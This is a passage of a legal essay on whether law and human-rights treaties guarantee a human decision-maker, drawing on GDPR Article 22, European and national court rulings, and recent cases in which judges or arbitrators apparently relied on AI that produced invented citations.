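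A single system is easier to correct because one repair can fix every future case. If five of an agency's 100 officials misread pay records, the agency would have to find and retrain each of them.

### Officials who can refuse

A government that wants to deny benefits unlawfully needs many officials to cooperate if humans make the decisions. Some will object, some will tell a journalist, and others will quietly keep applying the law. If one model makes all the decisions, the government may need only the cooperation of the person who edits the model's instructions. On this argument, human decision-makers are valuable partly because there are many of them and each can refuse.

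Huq discusses several arguments about how machines could affect government as a whole. One is that machines make state power cheaper to use, so the state will use it more, and that a right to a human decision would slow this down. Huq gives the example of lethal drones, where keeping a person involved might prevent a rapid increase in their use. But he says that whether slowing the state down is desirable depends on the activity. Delay would be harmful in a program that pays hungry people. A government could therefore require a person for refusals and penalties but let software approve claims by itself.

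Another argument is that machine learning gives more power to the state and large companies, which have the data and computers. Huq is sympathetic, but says it takes "heroic assumptions" to believe that scattered individuals could correct the imbalance by exercising a right. He points to criminal procedure, where defendants have had many rights for half a century but the state has often found other ways to get what it wants. Privacy law is also discouraging, since people with a right to control their data often give it away for very little.

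Huq also considers the argument that human officials divide authority among many people and let the law develop. A legislature can never fully control how officials will use their discretion, which may be a useful limit on its power. He answers that a political system can provide for reconsideration elsewhere, and that the argument supports designing institutions well rather than giving each person a right to a human decision-maker. Part of his discussion assumes that a machine's goals must be fully specified in advance. That is less true of language models, which an agency can tell to apply "good cause". But if one model interprets the phrase for the whole state, authority is still concentrated.

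I agree with Huq that an individual right is an awkward way to keep power dispersed. If an agency provided human decisions only on request and few people asked, it could let most of its officials go, leaving hardly anyone to refuse an unlawful order. But Huq may underestimate what one person's case can do. An individual right can protect everyone if a court uses it to rule on the system itself. Tumey appealed a $100 fine, and the Supreme Court condemned an arrangement that Ohio had offered to every village in the state.

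The more serious objection is that officials often don't refuse. A government can pressure, transfer or dismiss them. Nevada planned to investigate whenever a referee disagreed with its software, which would discourage independence. Officials can also misuse their freedom, for instance by refusing benefits to people they dislike. Nobody can threaten a model with dismissal or offer it a promotion. If the agency has to publish the model's instructions and an outside auditor checks every change, a fixed model might be harder to influence than a hearing officer employed by one of the parties.

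Whether a model resists unlawful instructions would depend on who controls changes to it. A developer could train a model to reject such instructions, but an agency that can switch models could choose one that follows them. An independent office could prevent that as long as it stayed independent. If a government took over the office, it could change how the model decides every case in the state overnight, whereas replacing a thousand officials takes time and people are likely to notice.

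## Do European law and human-rights treaties require a human decision?

European Union law already includes part of a right to a human decision. Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted machine decisions by companies and government agencies. But the GDPR is ordinary legislation, which is easier to change than a human-rights treaty, and its exceptions let governments automate a great deal. The two most relevant human-rights treaties guarantee a fair "tribunal" but don't specify whether its members must be human.

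### Article 22 and its exceptions

Under Article 22, people have the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A refusal of unemployment benefits like Ruth Adams's would count. The text, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, allows such a decision if:

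- it is necessary for a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorizes it and includes suitable safeguards
- the person explicitly consents

An organization that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. When a law authorizes the automation, Article 22 requires only "suitable measures" and leaves the details to that law. A recital, an explanatory passage in the regulation's preamble, says the safeguards should include human intervention in every case, but recitals are not binding by themselves. Government agencies will usually rely on a law, so Adams's right to a human would depend heavily on her country's statute. A separate EU directive on policing is stricter, requiring at least a right to human intervention whenever a law lets police or prosecutors make solely automated decisions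 that harm someone.

The GDPR does not define human intervention. In guidelines from 2018, European data protection regulators said a reviewer must have the authority and ability to change the decision, so a call center worker who can only read out a refusal would not be enough.

For several years lawyers also disagreed about whether Article 22 bans machine decisions outside the exceptions or only lets people object to them. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022) point out in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* that the answer has far-reaching consequences. If people had to object, an agency could automate its decisions and provide a human only to the few who complained. A ban protects everyone, including people who never learn that a machine decided their case.

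### When a score is the decision

The EU's Court of Justice settled that disagreement in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, which also dealt with an obvious way around Article 22. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, called OQ in the case, after receiving a poor score. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in broad terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

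The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ would have had no right to an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not have given one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

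After *SCHUFA*, organizations will find it harder to satisfy Article 22 by having a person review the machine's output if that person nearly always follows it. In Catherine Taylor's case, the counselor rejected what the screening report implied, so the report did not count as the decision. It might have if the counselor had refused every applicant with a reported conviction. In *Loomis*, by contrast, the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted a secret score because a judge had also considered other factors.

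Credit scores are still lawful under the ruling if they fit one of the exceptions, and the Court left it to the German court to decide whether German law validly authorized them. The Court also gave no threshold for "draws strongly", though a bank that follows the score 95 percent of the time probably does so.

In February 2025 the Court ruled on the GDPR's right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit as too poor. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not meet this requirement, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might.

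If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's. American claimants have had to sue for similar disclosure, as in the Idaho care budget case. But the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling would be hard to apply to a language model, since the model's explanation may not describe the procedure it actually applied.

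### Changing the statutes

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The proposal replaces the right not to be subject to machine decisions with a rule on when organizations may make them, and it keeps the same three exceptions. It also clarifies that a machine decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission was moving away from a general ban. The EU's data protection regulators said the change needed clarification, according to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*.

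National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, resisted part of the change. In April 2026 the Council's presidency proposed a compromise that kept the prohibition and its limited exceptions (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, 2026). A June draft also kept the right not to be subject to machine decisions and the right to human intervention (Council of the EU, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament*, 2026). Both documents incorporated the Commission's point about contracts.

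The Council agreed its negotiating position in October, but talks cannot start until Parliament has one too (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). Until the institutions agree, the existing Article 22 applies. The outcome matters more to borrowers than to benefits claimants, because both the Commission's proposal and the June draft would still let governments authorize machine decisions by law.

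The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals with courts more directly. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if they help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them, stay alert to automation bias and override the output. One of the act's recitals goes further, saying that AI may support judges but the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity".

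This is the closest EU legislation comes to guaranteeing a human judge, and it appears in the preamble. The binding articles require that a person be able to oversee the system, but not that a person decide each case. For remote biometric identification, such as using face recognition on a crowd, the act generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Legislators did not require anything similar for court decisions, perhaps because national laws already assume that judges are human. Cornelißen also notes that amendments postponing some of the act's deadlines took effect in July 2026, which delays its protections.

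The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules generally permit machines to make significant decisions about people, but restrict this more tightly when the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records. An organization must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A decision counts as automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement", so having a person approve the machine's output without considering it should not be enough to avoid the rules.

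Britain has in effect moved from a ban with exceptions to human review on request, so people who never ask lose protection. But unlike Article 22, the new safeguards expressly include human intervention even when a law authorizes the decision. The change also shows how fragile a statutory right can be, since an ordinary act of Parliament replaced this one.

### France, Italy and Germany

National courts have also considered how far government may automate, sometimes on constitutional grounds. The table compares the main rules.

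| Country | What software may decide | What still needs a person | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Administrative decisions, if the agency can explain them in detail | Administrative appeals, and decisions that use sensitive data | A statute that the Constitutional Council upheld |
| Italy | Administrative decisions, including some that involve discretion | A check by someone able to confirm or reject the result | Rulings of the Council of State |
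| Germany | Administrative decisions that a statute permits and that involve no discretion; many tax and social security decisions | Most discretionary decisions, and court judgments | Statutes for agencies, the constitution for courts |

In 2018, the French Parliament passed a law that gave agencies more freedom to decide individual cases by algorithm alone. Senators challenged it before the Constitutional Council, which reviews laws before they take effect. The Council upheld the law because of its safeguards. An agency must state that it used an algorithm and, if asked, explain the algorithm's main features. If it cannot do so without revealing a protected secret, it may not rely on the algorithm alone. People can appeal to the agency, which may not decide the appeal by algorithm alone. They can then go to court.

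The Council added that the agency must understand its system well enough to explain to each person, in detail and intelligibly, how the system handled their case. An agency therefore may not rely solely on software that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval. A language model that stays the same between approved updates might meet that condition, but the agency would find it harder to explain in detail how the model handled each case.

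The French decision is the clearest example of a constitutional court treating human review as a reason to allow a machine to decide first. But the Council was assessing a law that already provided for human review, so the decision does not establish that the French constitution requires it in every case. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach to self-learning software in a 2022 case about screening airline passengers. EU law already required a person to check every match. The Court ruled out systems that could change their own criteria without human intervention, partly because passengers might not be able to find out why the system had flagged them and so could not challenge the match effectively.

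Italy's cases concerned schoolteachers whom the education ministry had used software to assign to jobs across the country. Some complained that it had sent them far from home without respecting their preferences or their place in the rankings. A regional court in Rome held that software could never replace the judgment of a human official. But in April 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, accepted automation for large, standardized procedures that involve no discretion. It treated the algorithm as an administrative rule in mathematical form, so teachers had to be able to understand it and judges had to be able to review it fully. The teachers won because nobody could explain how the software had assigned them.

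In December 2019 the same court said that agencies could also use algorithms for discretionary decisions, but it set three conditions: people must be able to know about the algorithm and understand it, it must not discriminate, and it must not be the only basis for the decision. Someone in the process must be able to check the result and confirm or reject it. This requirement for a human in the loop is stricter than the French rule. The court drew these conditions largely from European law, including Article 22, so they are not purely constitutional. Italy's parliament has since gone further for courts, with a 2025 law on AI under which only a judge may interpret and apply the law, assess facts and evidence, and issue rulings.

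The German constitution declares human dignity inviolable. According to the Federal Constitutional Court, the state violates dignity if it treats a person as a mere object. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* similarly describes Article 22 as protection against becoming the "mere object" of a machine decision. But Germany has not treated every automated decision as a violation of dignity. Its general law on administrative procedure permits fully automated decisions if a statute allows them and the agency has no discretion or room for judgment.

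Tax offices may assess people automatically unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case, and a taxpayer can create one by writing in a free-text box on the tax return. Social security offices may also decide automatically, but they must take account of relevant facts from the claimant that the automated procedure would otherwise miss. The text box seems an especially good idea because it lets someone like Adams explain her situation before the decision, and it takes up an official's time only when someone reports something unusual.

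Courts are different because the German constitution entrusts judicial power to "the judges", guarantees everyone their lawful judge, and gives them a right to be heard in court. German lawyers generally take this to mean human judges, though the Constitutional Court has not had to rule on an artificial one. Even so, German courts have long used computers to issue payment orders for unpaid debts without checking whether the creditor's claim is justified. A debtor who objects in time can have a judge decide the dispute, but if the debtor doesn't respond, the creditor may get an enforceable order that no judge has considered.

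### Does "tribunal" mean a human tribunal?

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing by "an independent and impartial tribunal established by law" in criminal cases and disputes over civil rights. The Convention binds 46 European countries and is separate from EU law. Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, has a similar guarantee and also requires the tribunal to be competent. The United States has ratified the Covenant but declared that its rights are not directly enforceable in American courts.

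Neither article prevents a benefits agency from letting software make the first decision. The European Court of Human Rights, which interprets the Convention, treats most disputes over welfare benefits as disputes about civil rights. But it does not require the agency to be a tribunal, as long as the claimant can take the case to one with "full jurisdiction", which normally means the power to examine both the facts and the law. So if a tribunal must be human, the Convention entitles claimants to a human judge at that later stage.

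*Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v. Iceland* (2020) is probably the best support in the European Court of Human Rights' case law for requiring a human tribunal. Iceland's justice minister had appointed judges to a new appeal court in place of candidates an expert committee had rated more highly. The Court held that a tribunal must by its nature consist of judges chosen on merit, with both technical competence and "moral integrity". A language model might demonstrate competence, but it is hard to see how it could have moral integrity in the ordinary sense.

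However, the Court was concerned with political interference in choosing among human candidates. *Ástráðsson* therefore has the same weakness as *Morgan v. United States*, in which Chief Justice Hughes wrote about conscience when every possible decision-maker was a person. The Court has also long defined a tribunal by its function, which is to decide disputes under rules of law after a proper procedure. A program could arguably do that. The Court also interprets the Convention in light of present-day conditions, so its drafters' assumption in 1950 that judges would be human does not settle its current meaning.

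### The UN report and the case for a new right

Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN's Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, argues that the guarantee of a fair tribunal in human-rights treaties already "requires access to a human judge" (*Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*, 2025). She calls on governments to uphold this right. The judges she consulted agreed that AI must never make final decisions in place of a person. Some argued that family cases need human understanding, some that a criminal defendant's dignity depends on a human deciding guilt, and others that AI cannot reason.

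The report also notes that the UN Human Rights Committee considers the right to a competent, independent and impartial tribunal absolute. If a human judge is part of that right, no saving in time or money could justify an artificial one. This rule would be demanding for a country like Brazil, where the report says more than 80 million cases are waiting for judgment. But Satterthwaite accepts that AI can speed up other work. Brazil's Supreme Court uses a system called VICTOR that takes seconds to check whether a case is admissible, while a person takes 44 minutes on average.

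Satterthwaite makes no exception for small claims, reasoning that people may depend heavily on the outcome and should not have to give up human adjudication. She does not discuss whether someone could choose an artificial judge to get a faster answer. She is also skeptical of human oversight, since a judge who relies on an AI summary may overlook evidence the summary left out, and checking everything by hand would use up the time the software saved.

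Her position is useful to anyone arguing for the right, but the report gives little legal argument for it and cites no ruling or treaty provision requiring a judge to be human. A Special Rapporteur is an independent expert whose reports do not bind governments. The Human Rights Committee's general comments are not binding either, though they carry more weight because the Committee monitors compliance with the Covenant. Its 2007 comment on fair trials does not discuss artificial judges.

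Yuval Shany, an international lawyer who once chaired that committee, argues for recognizing a right to a human decision in *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision Under International Human Rights Law* (2023). Calling the right new implies that existing treaties do not fully guarantee it. A new right could cover decisions that Articles 6 and 14 leave to agencies, such as an initial refusal of benefits. But governments would have to agree to it, and many of them are automating those decisions.

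Farooqui (2026), in *A Procedural Right to a Human Judge*, takes a position between the two. He argues that Articles 6 and 14 implicitly require a human judge and that lawmakers should make the requirement explicit. He concedes that European courts have not yet faced the question, but he expects an artificial judge to have difficulty satisfying Article 6, because it might not count as a tribunal "established by law" and could not easily meet a court's duty to examine each side's arguments carefully.

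The second point is weaker now that language models can at least write an accessible explanation, even if it does not always match their actual reasoning. Farooqui describes an algorithmic judge that cannot explain its reasoning in accessible language. His stronger argument, which he takes from the legal scholar Marcin Górski, is that an algorithm is not independent because it lacks a conscience of its own and remains a tool of the people who design and control it.

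Farooqui also cites the Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe, which in 2021 called for a right to a human judge "at all stages of the proceedings". The council represents lawyers, who have a professional interest in how courts work, and its statement is advocacy. His claim that a consensus is forming fairly describes the literature he reviews, but agreement among scholars, lawyers and judges does not create a rule that litigants can enforce.

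His own version of the right, which is more modest than its name suggests, would require human judges to make or "superintend" final judicial decisions. Litigants would get much of what they want from a human judge if superintending means reading the file and taking responsibility for the ruling, but not if it means supervising a system that issues thousands of rulings.

The right could become binding in several ways. The European Court of Human Rights could read it into Article 6 when somebody challenges a judgment written by a machine, and its ruling would bind the country concerned. European governments could add a protocol to the Convention, but it would bind only the countries that ratified it. A country could also pass its own law, as Italy did for its courts, although a later parliament could repeal it.

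## What have courts in other countries held?

In July 2026, a South African judge wrote that letting a machine decide a court case would violate the country's constitution. The case was a dispute between divorced parents over their children's school, and she did not find that a machine had decided it.

### A school dispute in Johannesburg

*FJL v TGO* (2026), a case in the High Court of South Africa, involved a wealthy father who had agreed in his 2019 divorce to pay for his two children's private schooling. He stopped paying the fees in March 2025, and in November he asked the court to move the children to a public school. An acting judge, a lawyer serving temporarily on the court, refused and ordered that they stay. When the father tried to appeal, the acting judge ruled that the order would remain in force in the meantime. The father challenged this second ruling before a panel of three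 judges.

Shortly before the hearing, the father's lawyers filed a list of 11 discrepancies in the second ruling, though the table in the panel's judgment has 12. The acting judge had given wrong citations for some real cases and attributed passages to cases that did not contain them. He had also cited a nonexistent case, "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA", in five paragraphs. The mother's lawyers agreed that the list was accurate. The acting judge had credited some of the references to the mother's junior counsel, who had not supplied them.

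Justice Ingrid Opperman thought AI was the most plausible explanation, at least for the Lubbe case. But the acting judge had not yet had a chance to explain himself, so she made no finding that he had used it. She said she would send her judgment to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates lawyers, for investigation.

Opperman then considered what would follow if "the true decision maker was a machine". She would not have hesitated to find a violation of section 34 of the constitution, which entitles everyone to a fair and public hearing of their legal disputes in a court or, in suitable cases, before another independent and impartial body. In her view, a judge who leaves the decision to a robot breaks the oath of office and denies the litigant a hearing before a court.

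Her statement is obiter dictum, because she never found that AI had made the decision. The other two judges declined to discuss AI. All three judges let the children stay at their school, and Opperman reached that result by considering the question afresh under real precedents.

*The right to a human judge*, an article from the South African law firm Webber Wentzel, argues that the text of the country's constitution supports such a right. Section 174 allows any suitably qualified "woman or man" to become a judicial officer, and judges must take an oath. This is a firmer basis for requiring a human than the word "tribunal" in the European Convention. It is less helpful outside the courts, because section 34 also allows other forums and section 174 does not specify who may run them.

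### An arbitrator's invented authorities

Three months earlier, a judge of the Superior Court of Québec in Montreal had drawn the conclusion that Opperman avoided, in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). A care provider had claimed about C$1.2 million from the public health authority. The provider said it had made beds available for adults in care but received no payment until its first client arrived. Its agreement with the authority allowed 90 days to give notice of a disagreement, but its association gave notice almost three years after the authority refused to pay. After a half-day hearing, the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim as too late.

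Jeanniot supported his legal reasoning with an article, three court decisions and an arbitration award, none of which existed. The reference numbers for the court decisions led to unrelated cases. The health authority argued that the court needed expert evidence before it could conclude that Jeanniot had used AI. Justice Martin Sheehan disagreed, because in a civil case he had to decide only what was more likely than not. He concluded that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and failed to check the result, and he annulled Jeanniot's award. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes this as apparently the first time a state court has set aside an award drafted by AI.

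Sheehan's inference is open to question. The invented authorities are strong evidence that Jeanniot did not check his sources, but he might have made up his mind at the hearing and then asked a chatbot for cases to support his decision. Sheehan would probably answer that writing the reasons is part of deciding. Judges often discover that their first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it, according to an earlier Quebec ruling that Sheehan quoted.

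He also cited the maxim "he who decides must hear", which is almost identical to the rule in the American *Morgan* litigation, and quoted a court's explanation that a litigant is truly heard only by the person who will decide the case. The care provider and its association had withdrawn their claim that Jeanniot denied them a hearing, so the lawyer Barry Sookman goes a little too far when he presents the ruling as an application of this maxim. Sheehan annulled the award because Jeanniot had not followed the agreed procedure. The parties had chosen him from a list of ten arbitrators and were entitled to expect that he would decide. This part of the reasoning would not help someone applying for a government benefit, who usually has no say in who decides.

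Sheehan also limited the ruling by allowing that an award might stand if the arbitrator made only minimal use of AI or used it on a minor issue. He left open whether a court hearing an ordinary appeal, or reviewing an agency, could uphold a correct decision despite the defect. Jeanniot's result may have been correct, since Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a similar notice requirement in another contract. A new arbitrator could therefore dismiss the claim again.

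### How much damage a false citation does

India's Supreme Court took a stricter view in July 2026, in *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd*. A tribunal in Mumbai had relied on six precedents when it let a bank begin insolvency proceedings against a company. Three of the citations were fictitious, and the other three led to real judgments that did not contain the quoted passages. The bank said that its lawyers had not supplied any of them and that the tribunal had done its own research. An appeal tribunal then repeated the list without noticing the problem.

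The Supreme Court declared that a ruling based on such material is "no decision in the eyes of the law", even if the material had no effect on the result. It sent the case back to the tribunal without expressing a view on who should win.

This rule is easy to apply because nobody has to find out whether a person or a machine really decided. But it can also cost someone a deserved victory because the judge was careless. Opperman quoted the Indian ruling, but she corrected the acting judge's errors herself and upheld his order. That seems better when the right answer is clear, especially when children are waiting to learn where they will go to school. Sheehan could not do this, since Quebec courts may not reconsider the merits of an arbitrator's award.

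The Indian judges welcomed AI as an aid but insisted on "a human in the loop at every stage". They acknowledged that court rulings could not settle how judges should use it, and noted that regulations were still under discussion. Kerala's High Court had already issued a policy in July 2025 that forbids trial judges from using AI to reach findings or judgments. Such a policy governs judges' conduct, and a litigant would still need a court to treat a breach as a reason to reopen her case.

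### The judge who published his questions to ChatGPT

Opperman found no case in Britain, Canada, Australia or the United States in which a judge had let AI determine the outcome. She did not discuss Colombia, where the Constitutional Court had already considered a judge's use of ChatGPT (ruling T-323 of 2024).

In early 2023 Juan Manuel Padilla, a labor judge in Cartagena, Colombia, had to decide whether a health insurer must waive fees for an autistic child's therapy. He asked ChatGPT whether the law exempted autistic children from such fees, and copied his questions and its answers into a ruling in the child's favor. Colombia's Constitutional Court held that he had not violated due process, because he had reached and justified his decision under Colombian law before he consulted the chatbot.

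The Court also stated that AI may not replace a human judge in assessing evidence, reasoning about the law or deciding a case. It connected this limit to the right to a "natural judge", the judge the law assigns to the case. It told judges to be open about using AI and to check its output, and it ordered the judiciary's governing council to issue guidelines.

T-323 carries more weight than Opperman's remark because it comes from a national constitutional court that was applying the right to due process. But Padilla had not let ChatGPT decide the case, so the Court did not have to overturn a ruling made by a machine. Its reasoning also depends on Padilla having reached his decision before he asked ChatGPT. If he had asked first and then found legal reasons to support the answer, his written ruling might have looked much the same.

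### Official rules in Quebec and China

In August 2026, Quebec's chief judges signed the Superior Court of Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* for all four levels of the province's courts. The Superior Court's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) reports that several judges had already been using AI tools on their own in 2024, without oversight. According to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026), guidelines became more urgent after a newspaper reported that a judge had cited nonexistent cases.

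The chief judges call judging an exclusively human act. They advise judges not to use generative AI to analyze facts, assess credibility, determine the outcome or write the reasons for a decision. Judges may use it to correct or translate texts other than draft judgments. They may also use it to put facts they have already identified in chronological order, or to summarize testimony without evaluating it. The permission to summarize testimony will be difficult to apply, because choosing what to leave out of a summary usually involves judging what matters.

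These guidelines are only recommendations, and they do not require judges to tell the parties that they used AI. The chief judges justify them partly by claiming that generative AI does not understand the law and cannot explain its reasoning in the legal sense. Those claims may become harder to defend if AI systems improve, but the chief judges' other argument, that a program cannot take responsibility for a judgment, does not depend on how well the program performs.

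China's official position is similar. In December 2022 its Supreme People's Court said in an opinion that AI may assist judges but never replace them, however advanced the technology becomes. Under the opinion, judges remain responsible for their rulings and may decline to use AI.

Stories about Chinese "AI judges" often exaggerate what the software does. In 2019 the Hangzhou Internet Court showed reporters an on-screen judge that questioned the parties, but human judges supervised the proceedings and could make the major rulings. In July 2022 the *South China Morning Post* reported on a more troubling system. Judges had to consult it in every case and explain in writing whenever they rejected its recommendation. The Supreme People's Court's opinion, issued five months later, appears to forbid compulsory consultation. But a judge who has to justify every disagreement will be tempted to agree,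 like the referees in Nevada's unemployment appeals. So the fact that humans decide cases in China doesn't show that they decide independently.

### Proving that a judge handed over a decision

False citations revealed the use of AI in South Africa, Quebec and India, and in Colombia the judge disclosed it himself. A judge who uses a more reliable tool, or who checks its citations, may leave no sign that software decided the case. This will become harder to detect as the software improves.

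Webber Wentzel explain why a South African litigant would struggle to prove it. Judges' deliberations are confidential, and judges do not reveal what their clerks contributed. Courts also presume that judges keep their oath unless there is cogent evidence that they have not. The 1941 *Morgan* ruling creates a similar difficulty in the United States. The firm found no binding rule anywhere that makes judges disclose their use of AI, though the Colombian ruling comes close. Official guidance differs considerably:

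| Jurisdiction or body | What judges should tell the parties about using AI |
|---|---|
| England and Wales | Generally nothing about research or preparatory work |
| New Zealand | Nothing; judges need not disclose that they used a chatbot |
| Quebec | No duty of disclosure in the guidelines |
| Council of Europe | Which parts of a decision generative AI helped produce |
| South Africa (draft policy, according to media reports) | Any material contribution to a court document, and which tool made it |

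Without disclosure, a litigant has to look for indirect evidence. In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, Dario Milo (2026) recalls a South African arbitration from 1999 in which he, then a trainee lawyer, wrote the first draft of the arbitrator's award. When the losing company saw this in the arbitrator's detailed fee notes, it claimed that the arbitrator had delegated the decision to his assistant.

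The Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the award because the parties had agreed that the assistant would do substantive work. It said the question was "whether the arbitrator exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues". This test is sensible for AI too, but it makes the litigant's task harder because she would have to show that the software decided the case, not only that it wrote the text. A judge can reach a conclusion alone and have a program write it up, or adopt a program's conclusion and put it in the judge's own words.

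If a judge pasted both sides' written arguments into a language model and signed the answer, the ruling might address an argument that nobody made, or credit a lawyer with a submission she never gave, as the acting judge's ruling did in Johannesburg. A long ruling issued an hour after a complicated hearing would also be suspicious. If the losing side entered the same documents into a popular model and got the same result, that would prove very little, because a careful judge and a good model should often agree. Software for detecting AI writing makes too many mistakes to settle whether a model wrote the ruling.

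The best evidence would be the judge's own records, such as the conversation with the model and the document's editing history. Quebec's guidelines include an optional checklist that covers whether the judge formed an analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of it. A higher court or disciplinary body could examine such a record in private, without giving it to the litigants. This would keep the judge's deliberations confidential while still allowing an investigation.

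A duty to disclose AI use would help more, because a reviewing court could then test what the judge said instead of trying to reconstruct what happened. Some judges might lie, but lying would itself be misconduct, and probably easier to prove than delegating a judgment.

### Government agencies

Agencies are usually open about automating decisions, so people who challenge those decisions seldom have to prove that software made them. They have to show that the law requires something other than an automated decision, and courts have helped them less than they have helped litigants whose judge or arbitrator seemed to rely on AI.

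In Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a majority of the Full Federal Court held that a decision requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion as well as an outward expression of it. A tax official had used template software to produce a letter telling Pintarich that the tax office would accept about A$839,000, including interest, and had not read the letter before it went out. Pintarich paid, and the tax office later demanded more interest. The majority held that the letter was not a decision to waive the rest of the interest, because the official had never considered a waiver.

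*Pintarich* therefore required human thought, but the requirement helped the agency, which was not held to a commitment because its official had not been paying attention. The requirement could also hurt people who receive automated refusals. Australian law lets people ask a court to review an agency's "decision", and under the majority's reasoning a fully automated refusal might not count as one. Justice Duncan Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal meaning of a decision has to keep up with how agencies now work.

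Australia's Parliament has passed laws in some fields, such as social security, that treat a computer's output as an official's decision. The mental process that the court required is therefore only a default rule, which Parliament can replace, and it doesn't give anyone a constitutional right to a human decision-maker.

Canada's Federal Court has dismissed challenges from immigration applicants who thought that Chinook, a spreadsheet tool officers use to view applicants' information, had decided their cases. In *ARIHQ*, the health authority cited these rulings to defend the arbitrator. Sheehan replied that the applicants had lost because the evidence showed that an officer, not Chinook, had made each decision. The cases do not establish whether the law required an officer to decide.

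South Africa's courts are now considering automation on a much larger scale. The Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to people with almost no income. Gaffley (2026), in *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant*, explains that people could apply only online, and that software checked their bank accounts and government databases. The system could count a temporary loan, or money received for someone else, as income. Outdated databases also probably made some unemployed people look employed. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022.

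The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants sued. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria struck down several of the SRD grant's regulations, including those that authorized the automated bank and database checks. It ordered the government to accept in-person applications and to stop counting one-off payments and gifts as income, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*.

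The ruling would help many applicants, but it did not give them a right to a human decision. Software could still decide a claim made at a government office. Even Gaffley, whose organization joined the appeal to warn about the dangers of automated decisions, accepts that they are not inherently unlawful. Opperman's reading of section 34 would not change this, because that section covers hearings before courts and other independent tribunals. An agency's first refusal falls under a separate constitutional right to lawful, reasonable and procedurally fair administrative action. An applicant who was refused the grant could use Opperman's argument only if a machine also decided her challenge before the independent tribunal or court.

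The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on August 25, 2026. As GroundUp reports, counsel for the social security agency argued that about 15 million people were in the system and that replacing automation with human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis". He admitted that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said those people could appeal and have their information corrected. The applicants' lawyer replied that the order would only add an option for the minority who could not apply online.

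The warning about paralysis is a persuasive argument against having an official check 15 million people every month, but a much weaker one against having officials help the people the system refuses. The chance to correct errors on appeal is also less reassuring than it sounds, since Gaffley notes that appeals were online-only too. One of the judges asked about people "without the means to even buy a cellphone", who would have trouble using either process.

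The court had not issued its judgment by November 25 (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). The appeal suspended the High Court's order, so the government can keep using the automated checks in the meantime (Daily Maverick, 2026).

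## Are American courts likely to recognize the right?

Many American judges would probably share Justice Opperman's view that a machine may not decide a court case, but they have had little reason to say so in a ruling. Two disputes about judges and AI reached federal courts in 2026, and both ended on other grounds.

### Immunity in Nevada and fabrications in Mississippi

T. Matthew Phillips sued Nevada family court judge Mari Parlade in federal court, alleging that she had "relied wholly on artificial intelligence" to rule on his motions, without any human thought. In *Phillips v. Parlade* (August 2026), federal judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the lawsuit. Judges have absolute immunity from civil liability for their judicial acts, even malicious ones, unless they clearly lacked all jurisdiction. Phillips argued that a ruling made entirely by AI was not a judicial act.

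Navarro applied a four-part test, which Berman (2026) quotes in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made*. A court considers whether the act is a normal judicial function, whether it took place in the judge's chambers, whether the dispute centered on a case pending before the judge, and whether it arose from dealing with the judge in an official capacity. Issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, so Parlade was immune. Berman adds that no fact in the decision supports the claim that Parlade used AI at all.

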